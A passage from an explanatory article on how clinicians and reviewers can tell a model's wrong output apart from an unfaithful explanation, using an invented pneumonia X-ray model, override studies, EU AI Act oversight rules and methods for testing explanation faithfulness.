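A doctor could find the fault with the tool for changing inputs. If the doctor switched patient A's scanner from portable to fixed, the output would change, showing that the model relies on the scanner type. Under the framework, the doctor then judges again whether the explanation is acceptable. The doctor might now accept it, having just confirmed that it describes the model accurately. The case would then move from "invalid" to "generalized", and the system would record a success even though the patient still doesn't have pneumonia.

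Patient B's case could fall into the same category even if neither reader objected, since both would probably accept the explanation "without the opacity, the output would have been 'no pneumonia'". An expert who reads an explanation can judge only whether it is plausible, but Suffian and colleagues take the expert's agreement as a sign of higher fidelity.

### Output, explanation and further use

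An expert may veto a particular output, the explanation for it or further use of the model. Each veto needs different evidence, but a single accept-or-reject choice does not distinguish between them.

To reject an output, a doctor needs evidence about the patient, such as the film, blood tests or the later course of the illness. How the model reached the output doesn't matter. Patient A's output would be just as false if it had come from a careful reading of the lungs.

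The evidence needed to reject an explanation depends on the complaint. The film may show whether the explanation is true of the patient, but only a test of the model can show whether it misrepresents the model. If the complaint is that the reader can't understand or use the explanation, the reader's own account is good evidence, and no facts about the patient or the model are needed.

To reject further use of the model, the hospital needs many cases with confirmed diagnoses. It needs to know how often the model is wrong, for which patients and with what consequences. It also needs to know how well its doctors would do without the model, since a model that makes errors may still be better than none.

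| Case and displayed explanation | Output | Explanation | Further use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient A**, "portable scanner" | Reject | Keep, because it describes the model accurately | Suspend for portable scans if other cases confirm the pattern |
| **Patient A**, "lung opacity" | Reject | Reject, because there is no opacity | Check other cases, since nothing on the screen points to the scanner |
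| **Patient B**, "lung opacity" | Reject | Keep | Depends on how often heart failure leads to the same error |
| **A patient with pneumonia**, an opacity, a fever and a portable scan, "lung opacity" | Accept | Reject if a test shows that it omits the scanner | Suspend for portable scans if other cases confirm the pattern |

### How likely is it that the expert is right?

A veto is evidence that the output is wrong, and its strength depends on how accurate the expert and the model are. Suppose that the model is right in 90% of cases and the expert in 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the expert is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

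model wrong, expert right = 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085

model right, expert wrong = 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

share of disagreements in which the model is wrong = 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135) = 39%

If the expert is right 95% of the time, the two figures are 0.095 and 0.045, and the share rises to 68%. If errors are independent, the share exceeds 50% exactly when the expert is more accurate than the model.

Even the less accurate expert's veto raises the chance that the output is wrong from 10% to 39%. That justifies investigating the output, but not reversing it automatically. In 1,000 cases, the expert would disagree with 220 outputs. A hospital that always sided with the expert would correct 85 wrong outputs and replace 135 correct ones with wrong answers. It would also miss another 15 wrong outputs because the expert would make the same mistake.

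Overall accuracy can be the wrong figure to use, though. The invented model outputs "pneumonia" for every portable scan, so if 30% of patients with portable scans have pneumonia, it is right for only 30% of them. If the expert is still right 85% of the time, the calculation for this group is:

(0.70 × 0.85) / (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15) = 0.595 / 0.640 = 93%

The same doctor's veto is therefore much stronger evidence of a model error when the scan is portable than in an average case. The explanation "portable scanner" can't establish the diagnosis, but it suggests which group of patients the hospital should check.

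When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can correctly veto the model's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one. For example, the model may output "pneumonia" for patient B and the doctor may prefer chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when the patient has neither.

### When the expert and the model make the same mistakes

Doctors and models can err on the same patients for several reasons. An opacity caused by heart failure can mislead both. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses can learn the doctors' mistakes. A doctor who sees the output before making a diagnosis may also follow it, as many participants did in the experiments on wrong advice.

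Let c be the share of all cases in which both are wrong. With the model right 90% of the time and the expert 85%, the share of disagreements in which the model is wrong becomes:

(0.10 − c) / (0.25 − 2c)

| Both wrong (c) | Cases with a disagreement | Model wrong when they disagree | Model errors that draw no veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 22% | 39% | 15% |
| 5% | 15% | 33% | 50% |
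| 8% | 9% | 22% | 80% |

Shared errors make this expert's vetoes weaker evidence, because the expert would catch fewer of the model's remaining errors. The effect reverses for an expert who is more accurate than the model. If the expert is right 95% of the time and both are wrong in 4% of cases, the model is wrong in 86% of disagreements.

The last column is more worrying because a hospital that counted vetoes would see fewer of them as shared errors increased, and might conclude that the model was improving. To find the errors that nobody vetoed, it would have to confirm the diagnosis in a sample of cases where doctors had accepted the model's output. It can also reduce the model's influence by recording the doctor's diagnosis before showing the output, the order Morrison and colleagues used with bird experts.

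### When experts disagree with each other

A second expert can strengthen a veto or cancel it. Take two experts who are each right 85% of the time, with errors independent of each other's and of the model's. If both reject the output, the chance that the model is wrong is:

(0.10 × 0.85²) / (0.10 × 0.85² + 0.90 × 0.15²) = 78%

If one expert rejects the output and the other accepts it, the chance is 10%, the same as before either looked. But two radiologists reading patient B's film are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same opacity. A cardiologist with a heart ultrasound could add more information than a third radiologist.

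More evidence can settle a disagreement about a diagnosis. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts diagnosis, where people can in principle find out the truth, with predictions of what someone will do. If a model puts a defendant's chance of missing a court date at 20% and two judges disagree about whether that is too high, there may be no further evidence to examine. The defendant's failure to appear wouldn't settle it either, because one in five such defendants should fail to appear if the figure is right.

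An expert may also be inconsistent. *Talking Back* (2025) describes "skeptical learning", in which the software challenges a person whose new label seems to contradict an earlier one. The person can then retract the new label, change it or revise the earlier one. The paper also discusses letting the person answer by explaining how the two cases differ.

Suppose patient B's doctor vetoes "pneumonia", and the software retrieves an earlier patient who had the same three inputs as B and whom the doctor diagnosed with pneumonia. The doctor might realise that the veto was a mistake. But if the doctor replies that B has a failing heart, the reply supports the veto and identifies information that the model lacks. It also gives someone else a specific claim to check, though it doesn't prove that B has heart failure.

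### Overrides in a child-welfare service

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied overrides at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of placement outside the home at 18 or above, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

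A technical fault then made the tool miscalculate some inputs, often as zero. Staff therefore saw some scores that were too low or too high, although most were correct or nearly so. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions up to December 2017. Their full dataset covered 11,802 calls, including some from before the tool was introduced.

Staff used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Among cases that met the mandatory threshold when the researchers recalculated the score, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

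The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After investigation, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff compensated much less well for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

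These results suggest that people with good information can limit the damage from wrong scores, but not that staff recognised the scores as wrong. A worker who heard an alarming call and read the family's history might have opened an investigation whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, so staff evidently didn't discover it by overriding individual scores. In terms of the three vetoes, staff rejected many outputs without having grounds to reject further use of the tool.

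The study also measured error against the score the tool should have calculated, which could itself be a poor estimate of the child's risk. The errors came from wrong inputs, and staff could look up the correct ones. In Patient A's case, by contrast, the inputs are correct and the formula misuses them. Evidence from social workers' decisions is closer to the truth about a family, but it exists only for families that staff chose to investigate.

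The tool gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing its inputs could have led staff to trust the summary and stop checking the original records. They also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff might lack that skill, as might doctors who train with a diagnostic model from the start.

### Overrides in court, and a refusal to use the model

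People's overrides can introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Such overrides can increase racial disparities even if every judge believes they are correcting the model. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff's willingness to follow the tool worsened racial disparities.

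Overrides can also depend on the direction of the error. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, human mistakes had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations for violent offences. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones. A low number of overrides in such a court wouldn't show that its recommendations were accurate.

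Rejecting further use also risks losing a useful tool. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people may abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when clear evidence shows that it is more accurate than human judgment. If patient B's doctor refuses to use the model again after one error, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether the doctor is responding sensibly to a serious weakness or overreacting to an ordinary mistake.

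### A legal power to override

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to make a veto possible. Under Article 14 of the European Commission's consolidated text, the people overseeing such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. They must also be able to interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and stop the system safely.

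For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The power to stop further use lies mainly with the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 26 in the Commission's text requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

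These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission may limit Article 14 for some of the Annex I products if those laws already give equal or better protection.

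Article 86 in the Commission's text lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions the deployer makes using the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan applicant could use this right, but patient A probably couldn't if the pneumonia model were regulated only as a medical device.

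The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, so the article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear because the amendment postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

None of these articles requires anyone to correct a model after an override. Article 20 in the Commission's text requires a provider to take corrective action if it has reason to think that its system violates the Act, and to investigate the causes if it learns that the system presents a risk. A pattern of vetoes might give the provider such a reason, but the article doesn't mention overrides or set a number that would require an investigation. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation, but not to a corrected output. A bank could accurately explain how a biased model contributed to a refusal and leave the refusal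 and the model unchanged, unless another rule required it to act.

The amended Act covers most high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If retraining a model to ignore the scanner counted as a significant change, fixing the fault would trigger the full set of duties, which would not apply if the fault were left alone.

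In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes a clearer way to enforce Article 86. It wants official guidelines to let people complain if a deployer doesn't comply with their request for an explanation. That would help an applicant who receives no explanation or a meaningless one. An applicant who receives an accurate explanation of a wrong output would still need another ground for challenging the output.

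## How can a reviewer tell an explanation failure from a model error?

To find a model error, someone has to compare the output with the patient. To find an unfaithful explanation, someone has to compare the explanation with the model. A doctor who compares only the explanation with the patient can't tell which of the two has failed. Four steps keep these comparisons apart:

1. Judge the output against evidence that doesn't come from the model, if possible before reading the explanation.
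2. Change what the explanation names, run the model again and see whether the output changes.
3. Check whether the fault recurs in similar cases.
4. Look for its source.

The first step must precede the others because reviewers can't unread an explanation, and plausible written explanations made people in the X-ray study more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Rerunning the model can wait because the result doesn't depend on what the reviewer has read. The third step needs the result of the second, since only a faithful explanation shows which cases count as similar. Tracing the source takes the most work and the most access to the model, and it is easier once several cases show the same fault.

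### Judging the output

The radiologist should write down a diagnosis for patient A before opening the model's result. Evidence is independent if it would have been the same had the model given the opposite output. The film and the blood tests meet this standard, but a diagnosis from a colleague who had already seen the output does not. The later course of the illness is harder to interpret, because the output may have led to antibiotics, and a patient who recovers on them might have recovered anyway. A separate model trained on the same labels is likely to share the first model's mistakes.

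For patient A, clear lungs are strong evidence against pneumonia. Patient B's X-ray fits both pneumonia and heart failure, so a reviewer who checked only the X-ray might record the output as right. An ultrasound of the heart could correct that mistake.

If the reviewer has no way to settle the diagnosis yet, they should record the output as undecided and continue, because the next step doesn't depend on it.

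### Changing what the explanation names

With the small model, the second step is a matter of switching one input and recalculating.

| Case and explanation | Change | New score | New output | Did the output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient A**, "fever" | Remove the fever | 1.0 | Pneumonia | No |
| **Patient A**, "portable scanner" | Fixed scanner | −0.8 | No pneumonia | Yes |
| **Patient B**, "lung opacity" | Remove the opacity | −0.8 | No pneumonia | Yes |
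| **A patient with pneumonia** and all three features, "lung opacity" | Remove the opacity | 1.2 | Pneumonia | No |

An explanation that cites "fever" for patient A's output is unfaithful. One that cites "portable scanner" is faithful, and it reveals a model error, because A doesn't have pneumonia and the use of a portable scanner isn't evidence of it. Patient B's explanation passes the same test, but the output for B is still wrong.

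The finding on fever depends on the exact claim in the explanation. The claim "Fever raised the score by 0.2" would be true, but "The output is 'pneumonia' because of the fever" is false.

Testing whether a model relied on an opacity in an X-ray requires editing the image. Suppose the explanation reads "lung opacity" but the radiologist sees clear lungs. A developer could replace the lungs with those from a normal X-ray and run the model again. If the output changes, the model was responding to something in the lungs, and the explanation may accurately report a false detection. If the output stays the same, the lungs weren't necessary for it, and the explanation probably omits something.

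### Why the reader's impression is not enough

It would be much easier to ask doctors whether an explanation helped them understand the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such impressions match people's ability to predict a model's output. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve contained a decisive peak or valley among bumps of similar size. A heatmap showed participants where to look. In one group, the heatmap's underlying region matched the decisive feature exactly. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback.

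| Faithfulness of the explanation | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have given 50%. People did significantly worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% faithful than with fully faithful ones, but the difference between 100% and 85% faithfulness was inconclusive.

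At 55% faithfulness, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100%. Average ratings therefore fell as the explanations got worse, but an individual's rating was not very informative. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better when the explanations were fully faithful, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43, but most of these correlations were close to zero in the other groups. A doctor reading an explanation doesn't know how faithful it is, and so can't tell whether their feeling of understanding is reliable.

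Of the 51 people who received faithful explanations, 28 still predicted fewer than 80% of the outputs correctly. An explanation can pass every test against the model and still fail because its reader can't use it. To check for that, a hospital could ask doctors what the model would output for patient A with a fixed scanner, then run the model and compare its output with their predictions.

The curves were abstract so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge, which a doctor would have, and the simulated AI never made a mistake. Baer and colleagues point out that when a model relies on a spurious pattern, an explanation can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the task. They propose a future experiment that varies accuracy about the model and accuracy about the task separately.

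### Deletion and insertion

Researchers have automated the removal test for images and text. In a deletion test, software removes the highest-ranked features step by step and records how the output changes. In an insertion test, it keeps the highest-ranked features and replaces the rest, for example with a blank background. Plotting the output at each step gives a curve, and the area under it is the test's score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

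These tests can mislead because the altered inputs look unlike anything in the training data. He and colleagues found that random deletion could beat real explanations. They also kept only the top features of small photographs, on a black background, and a detector flagged 99.99% of the results as unfamiliar. The older tests distinguished between explanation methods on handwritten digits, but most methods scored about the same on more complex images.

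Scores also depend on what replaces the missing part and on what the tester measures. Removing patient A's fever lowers the model's score without changing its output, so the fever matters in a test that measures changes in the score but not in one that counts changed outputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that one attribution method should in theory be unbeatable when the tester measures changes in probability, but may lose this advantage when the tester counts changed outputs.

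A good score on an insertion or deletion test can be weaker evidence than it seems. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of edits. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that saliency maps from a network with completely random weights did slightly better than noise on deletion tests, even though such a network has learned nothing to explain.

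A reviewer can also check whether the shares add up to the change in the model's score from a reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this check is trivial for methods designed to make the shares add up. For patient A, the correct shares are 2 for the scanner and 0.2 for the fever, which add up to 2.2. If a faulty program swapped them, the total would be the same.

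Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures. Here s is the model's score or probability for the output:

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(only the named features)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(everything except the named features)

infidelity = average of (change predicted by the shares − actual change)²

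Lower is better for sufficiency and infidelity, and higher is better for comprehensiveness. Measuring infidelity would reveal the swapped shares. Based on those shares, changing the scanner should lower patient A's score by 0.2, but the score falls by 2, so the squared error is 3.24.

The first two measures test different things about the pneumonia patient with all three features. The opacity alone gives a score of 0.5, and removing it leaves a score of 1.2. Both scores are enough for "pneumonia", so "lung opacity" is a sufficient reason for the output but not a necessary one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure has to be justified by the claim in the explanation and how people will use it. A reviewer needs the removal test to find out whether the model would have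 been right about patient A on another machine. To find out whether an opacity alone would have produced the output, the reviewer has to keep the opacity and remove everything else.

### Comparing methods and resetting the model

Another common check is to run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. In one example from He and colleagues, three methods explained why a network had flagged a piece of code as insecure. The same word counted for the output under one method, counted against it under another, and hardly mattered under the third. Such a conflict shows that the methods aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. Bove and colleagues warn that users may take unstable explanations as proof of an unfair model and reject the whole system.

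Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence too. On the intensive care unit where every scan is portable, any method that compares patient A with the unit's average gives the scanner a share of zero, so several such methods would agree and all miss the cause. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them more often, but accepts that agreement doesn't in itself make a model easier to interpret. When explanations disagree, similar test scores don't show which one to trust. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that explanations of ChatGPT's outputs disagreed strongly even though they scored about equally well on faithfulness.

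*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a different check, in which researchers reset the model's weights to random values and produce the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), one method clearly failed because its map showed the outline of a bird whichever layer the researchers reset. In a related check, researchers train a second model on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that most methods' maps of a handwritten zero looked much the same for this model as for a properly trained one.

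A failure on this test may depend as much on the images as on the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. The test also sets a low standard, because a method whose maps changed arbitrarily with the weights would pass. It evaluates the method in general, so it can't show whether the explanation of patient A's output is faithful.

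### Searching for a counterexample

For some models, software can check an explanation against every possible input. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translate the model into a logical formula. A solver then looks for an input that has all the features the explanation names but gets a different output. If no such input exists, the named features guarantee the output.

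In their example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a method that gives explanations as rules, attributed this to the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model classified it as an amphibian. The researchers' software repaired the rule by naming the pit viper's tail, its backbone and its lack of feathers, milk, fins and legs. The model would classify any animal with these six properties as a reptile.

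Ignatiev and colleagues checked explanations on five datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. They found counterexamples to more than 80% of Anchor's explanations on four of the datasets and to 3.0% on the fifth. For LIME, the share with counterexamples ranged from 24.0% to 94.1%. Checking an explanation took less than 1.5 seconds on average, even on the slowest dataset.

These percentages overstate how often the explanations were unfaithful in the ordinary sense. LIME describes which features mattered near one case, which is weaker than a guarantee over all inputs. An unrestricted search can also return impossible counterexamples, such as a milk-giving animal with feathers and fins. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) adds background knowledge as constraints to rule these out. The method also requires a manageable formula. Ignatiev and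 colleagues used collections of small decision trees and found the calculations far more efficient for these than for neural networks.

The invented model has only eight possible inputs, so a reviewer can search for counterexamples by hand. A patient with only a fever scores −0.8 and is a counterexample to the explanation "fever". Every patient with a portable scan scores at least 1, so "portable scanner" has no counterexample. This proves that it explains the model's output, even though a portable scan is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. "Lung opacity" has no counterexample either, since every patient with an opacity scores at least 0.5. It therefore also passes the test when applied to the pneumonia patient with all three features, although it leaves out the scanner's larger contribution.

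### Looking at similar cases

If the removal test suggests that the scanner affected the output, the reviewer can collect other portable scans without an opacity, confirm the diagnoses and compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on scans from fixed machines. The sample should include outputs that doctors accepted. It should also be large enough, because even if the model makes no errors in 20 similar cases, its true error rate for such cases could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

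The reviewer also needs to check the explanation on those cases. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful for every mix of cases. For example, the rule "the model outputs 'pneumonia' if there is an opacity" misdescribes the invented model only for portable scans without an opacity. If the two features are independent, the rule fails for 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of patients in the hospital where 25% of scans are portable and 40% of patients have an opacity. On a unit where every scan is portable and opacities are equally common, it fails for 60%.

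A test set should contain wrong outputs as well as right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends checking whether an explanation of a model reproduces the model's exact wrong answers, because an explanation that reproduces only the right answers can't account for the errors.

### Tracing the error to its source

A wrong output may come from mislabelled training examples, a spurious cue, a missing input or an unusual case. The first two leave traces in the training data, and *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for them. The software estimates how much the model's error on one case would change without a particular training example. It then sorts the most influential examples into four groups by whether they support or oppose the output and whether they carry the same label.

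For patient A, the supporting examples labelled "pneumonia" would probably be mostly portable scans. Those labelled "no pneumonia" would be mostly fixed scans, showing the contrast the model had learned. Portable scans labelled "no pneumonia" would oppose the output. A reviewer who saw scanner type vary with the label like this would have good reason to suspect a spurious cue.

Nematov and colleagues used this pattern to investigate a picture of a fish that a model had labelled a dog. People appeared in the supporting dog pictures but didn't play the same role in the contrasting fish pictures. They then looked at other misclassified fish and found people in those pictures too. That supports the diagnosis that the person contributed to the wrong label, but it doesn't show how many pictures of fish with people the model classified correctly. Removing the person from the original picture and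 running the model again would be a more direct test.

To detect a mislabelled training set, someone has to check the supporting examples against the original records. If X-rays of patients with heart failure were labelled "pneumonia", they might be among the examples that most strongly support the model's output for patient B. In one test, researchers added 110 French text messages to a spam dataset, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. When the software explained why the model classed a French message as spam, 99% of the supporting examples were French messages labelled spam, and 90% of the opposing examples were French messages labelled legitimate.

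Influence scores are approximations, and researchers disagree about how reliable they are for deep networks. Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE only on tasks with two possible labels. In their study with 33 volunteers, 88% of the more experienced participants and 67% of the others agreed that AIDE helped them understand a wrong prediction. The study didn't compare AIDE with another method, and it relied on the kind of self-report that tracked real understanding poorly in the experiment with curves.

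A reviewer can check for a missing input by supplying the relevant evidence and seeing whether the output becomes right. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* applies this test to text by giving a model the passage that people marked as evidence. If the model then answers correctly and had missed that passage before, the error came from failing to find it. If it had already found the passage along with other text, the extra text had misled it, which is a likely cause of errors on the SciFact dataset. On the health dataset HealthFC, supplying the passage typically corrected the errors of both models tested.

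The test can't work for patient B, because the invented model has no input for information about the heart. But another patient has the same three inputs as B and does have pneumonia. The model must give both patients the same output, so it will be wrong about one of them whatever its weights are. Two cases with identical inputs and different confirmed diagnoses show that the inputs aren't enough to tell the cases apart. Real X-rays are never identical, so the evidence there will usually be a set of very similar X-rays with different diagnoses.

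A reviewer identifies an unusual case mostly by ruling out other causes of the error. The reviewer finds that the training data contain few comparable patients, that those few have correct labels, and that the model does not repeat the error in common types of patient. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can help, but the detector in the study of deletion tests also flagged about 10% of ordinary images, so the error in a flagged case may have another cause.

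### From test results to a diagnosis

| Output against the evidence | Explanation against the model | Similar cases | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes and names proper evidence | No pattern of errors | No failure found |
| Right | Passes but names a spurious cue | Errors recur with the cue | Biased model that was right this time |
| Right | Fails | No pattern of errors | Explanation failure |
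| Wrong | Passes | No pattern of errors | Single model error, as for patient B if such cases are rare |
| Wrong | Passes | Errors recur | Biased model, as for patient A with "portable scanner" |
| Wrong | Fails | Either | Both failed, as for patient A with "fever" |
| No reliable diagnosis yet | Passes or fails | Either | Model error cannot be decided; the finding on the explanation stands |
| Right or wrong | Nobody can run the test, or suitable tests conflict | Either | Explanation failure cannot be decided; the finding on the output stands |

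When both the model and the explanation have failed, the explanation doesn't help a reviewer find the model's fault. If the model has only three inputs, the reviewer can change each one in turn and soon trace the error to the scanner. With an image, someone needs a better explanation method or a good guess about what to change.

Sometimes an apparent mistake comes from a flaw in the test. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined apparent mistakes by a model that describes features inside a language model, and attributed 43.5% of them to poor reference labels and 11% to the language model that judged the answers. For written reasoning, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) concludes that all current measures of faithfulness are only proxies, so the last row of the table may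 often be the most accurate result.

A clinician can usually complete only the first step and contribute cases to the third. To change an input and rerun the model, a clinician needs an interactive tool, or help from the supplier or a hospital data team with access to the model. Deletion tests and comparisons between methods need many such runs. Resetting the weights or translating the model into a formula requires its internal parameters, so normally only the developer or an auditor with the same access can do it. Tracing an error to training examples requires the training data as well.

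Routine care sometimes provides an approximate removal test. If patient A needs another X-ray the next day and staff take it on a fixed machine, a change in the model's output to "no pneumonia" would suggest that the scanner had affected the first result. A's condition might also have changed overnight, so several such pairs of scans would be much better evidence than one.

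## When is a revised explanation the right response?

If the screen shows "lung opacity" for patient A, the explanation should be replaced whether or not the model is fixed, because A's lungs are clear and no opacity contributed to the score. If the screen shows "portable scanner", a doctor may like the explanation even less, but replacing it would hide the actual basis for the score. A doctor's dislike alone therefore doesn't justify a revision. The table lists four faults that do, with a check that the new explanation still describes the model.

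| Fault in the explanation | Revision | Check |
|---|---|---|
| It misreports the model | Another explanation method | Change the feature it names and see whether the output changes |
| Its reader can't use it | Fewer features or plainer terms | Ask the reader to predict the output for an altered case, then run the model |
| It proposes an impossible change | A limit on which features may change | Run the model on the new altered case and confirm that the output changes |
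| It answers a different question | Another comparison case or group | Compare the differences it predicts with the model's actual scores |

A second explanation method may also describe the model inaccurately, so a developer who switches methods should run the same test on the old and new explanations.

In an example from Martens and colleagues, a credit officer receives SHAP shares for 20 features, doesn't know what the numbers mean, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Plainer terms would help, but rewording can add a false claim. For example, "portable scanner" can fairly be reworded as "The hospital used a bedside X-ray machine". "The patient was too ill to move" would satisfy more doctors, but the model has no input for how ill a patient is.

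Putting an explanation in plainer terms sometimes means giving a different explanation. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of telling a patient at risk of diabetes to lower their blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eat 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient who thinks in terms of exercise and weight would do better with "run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg". This advice recommends different changes, so a developer has to run the model again to confirm that they change the output.

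The method BELLA can propose impossible changes because it has no list of features that people can alter. Radulovic and colleagues give the example of advising someone to become 10 years younger to avoid a cancer diagnosis. Nobody can follow that advice, but the model's prediction may depend on age in this way, and an auditor looking for age bias would want to know. Explanations for people who want to act on them should therefore limit which features may change, while a reviewer looking for faults should see the unrestricted version.

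An explanation can also answer the wrong question. Comparing patient A with the intensive care unit where every scan is portable gives the scanner a share of 0. To explain why the output was "pneumonia", a better comparison is with a fixed scan, which raises the share to 2. But changing the comparison can make an explanation less accurate. BELLA, for example, can explain why a model valued a customer at $551 rather than $1,000. Its average error across 12 datasets, adjusted for differences between them, was 0.05 for ordinary explanations and 0.14 for those that compare the output with a chosen value.

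### Building the reader's knowledge into the explanation

Some methods take the reader's knowledge into account from the start. Jeyasothy and colleagues propose a general recipe, in which software chooses the explanation with the best combination of two scores. One measures the explanation's quality by the method's usual standard, and the other measures how far it departs from what the user knows. For a simple rule that approximates a model, one version of the recipe is:

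cost = misfit to the model + λ × number of unfamiliar features

The software picks the rule with the lowest loss, and a larger λ gives more weight to the user's knowledge. Suppose a doctor expects a pneumonia model to use opacities and fever, so the scanner is the only unfamiliar feature. In the hospital where 25% of scans are portable and 40% of patients have an opacity, three possible rules compare as follows.

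| The output is "pneumonia" if there is… | Patients the rule gets wrong | Unfamiliar features | Cost if λ = 0.1 | Cost if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a portable scan or an opacity | 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| an opacity | 15% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| a portable scan | 30% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When λ is 0.1, the doctor sees the rule that describes the model perfectly. Raising λ to 0.2 removes the scanner from the rule, so the doctor sees one that gives "no pneumonia" for patient A, even though the model's output was "pneumonia". This can mislead the doctor even if nobody intends it to.

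Jeyasothy and colleagues also describe the opposite aim, telling users something they don't already know. The software then penalises familiar features. This aim better suits a reviewer looking for a model error, because the scanner is the feature a doctor is least likely to think of.

For counterfactuals, they built a method called KICE, which minimises:

|x − e|² + λ × |x − e|² (unfamiliar features only), subject to f(e) ≠ f(x)

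Here x is the original case, e is the altered case and f gives the model's output. The first term is the total squared change, and the second adds a penalty for changes to unfamiliar features. The final condition requires the output to change, so every counterfactual that KICE returns is true of the model, however large λ is.

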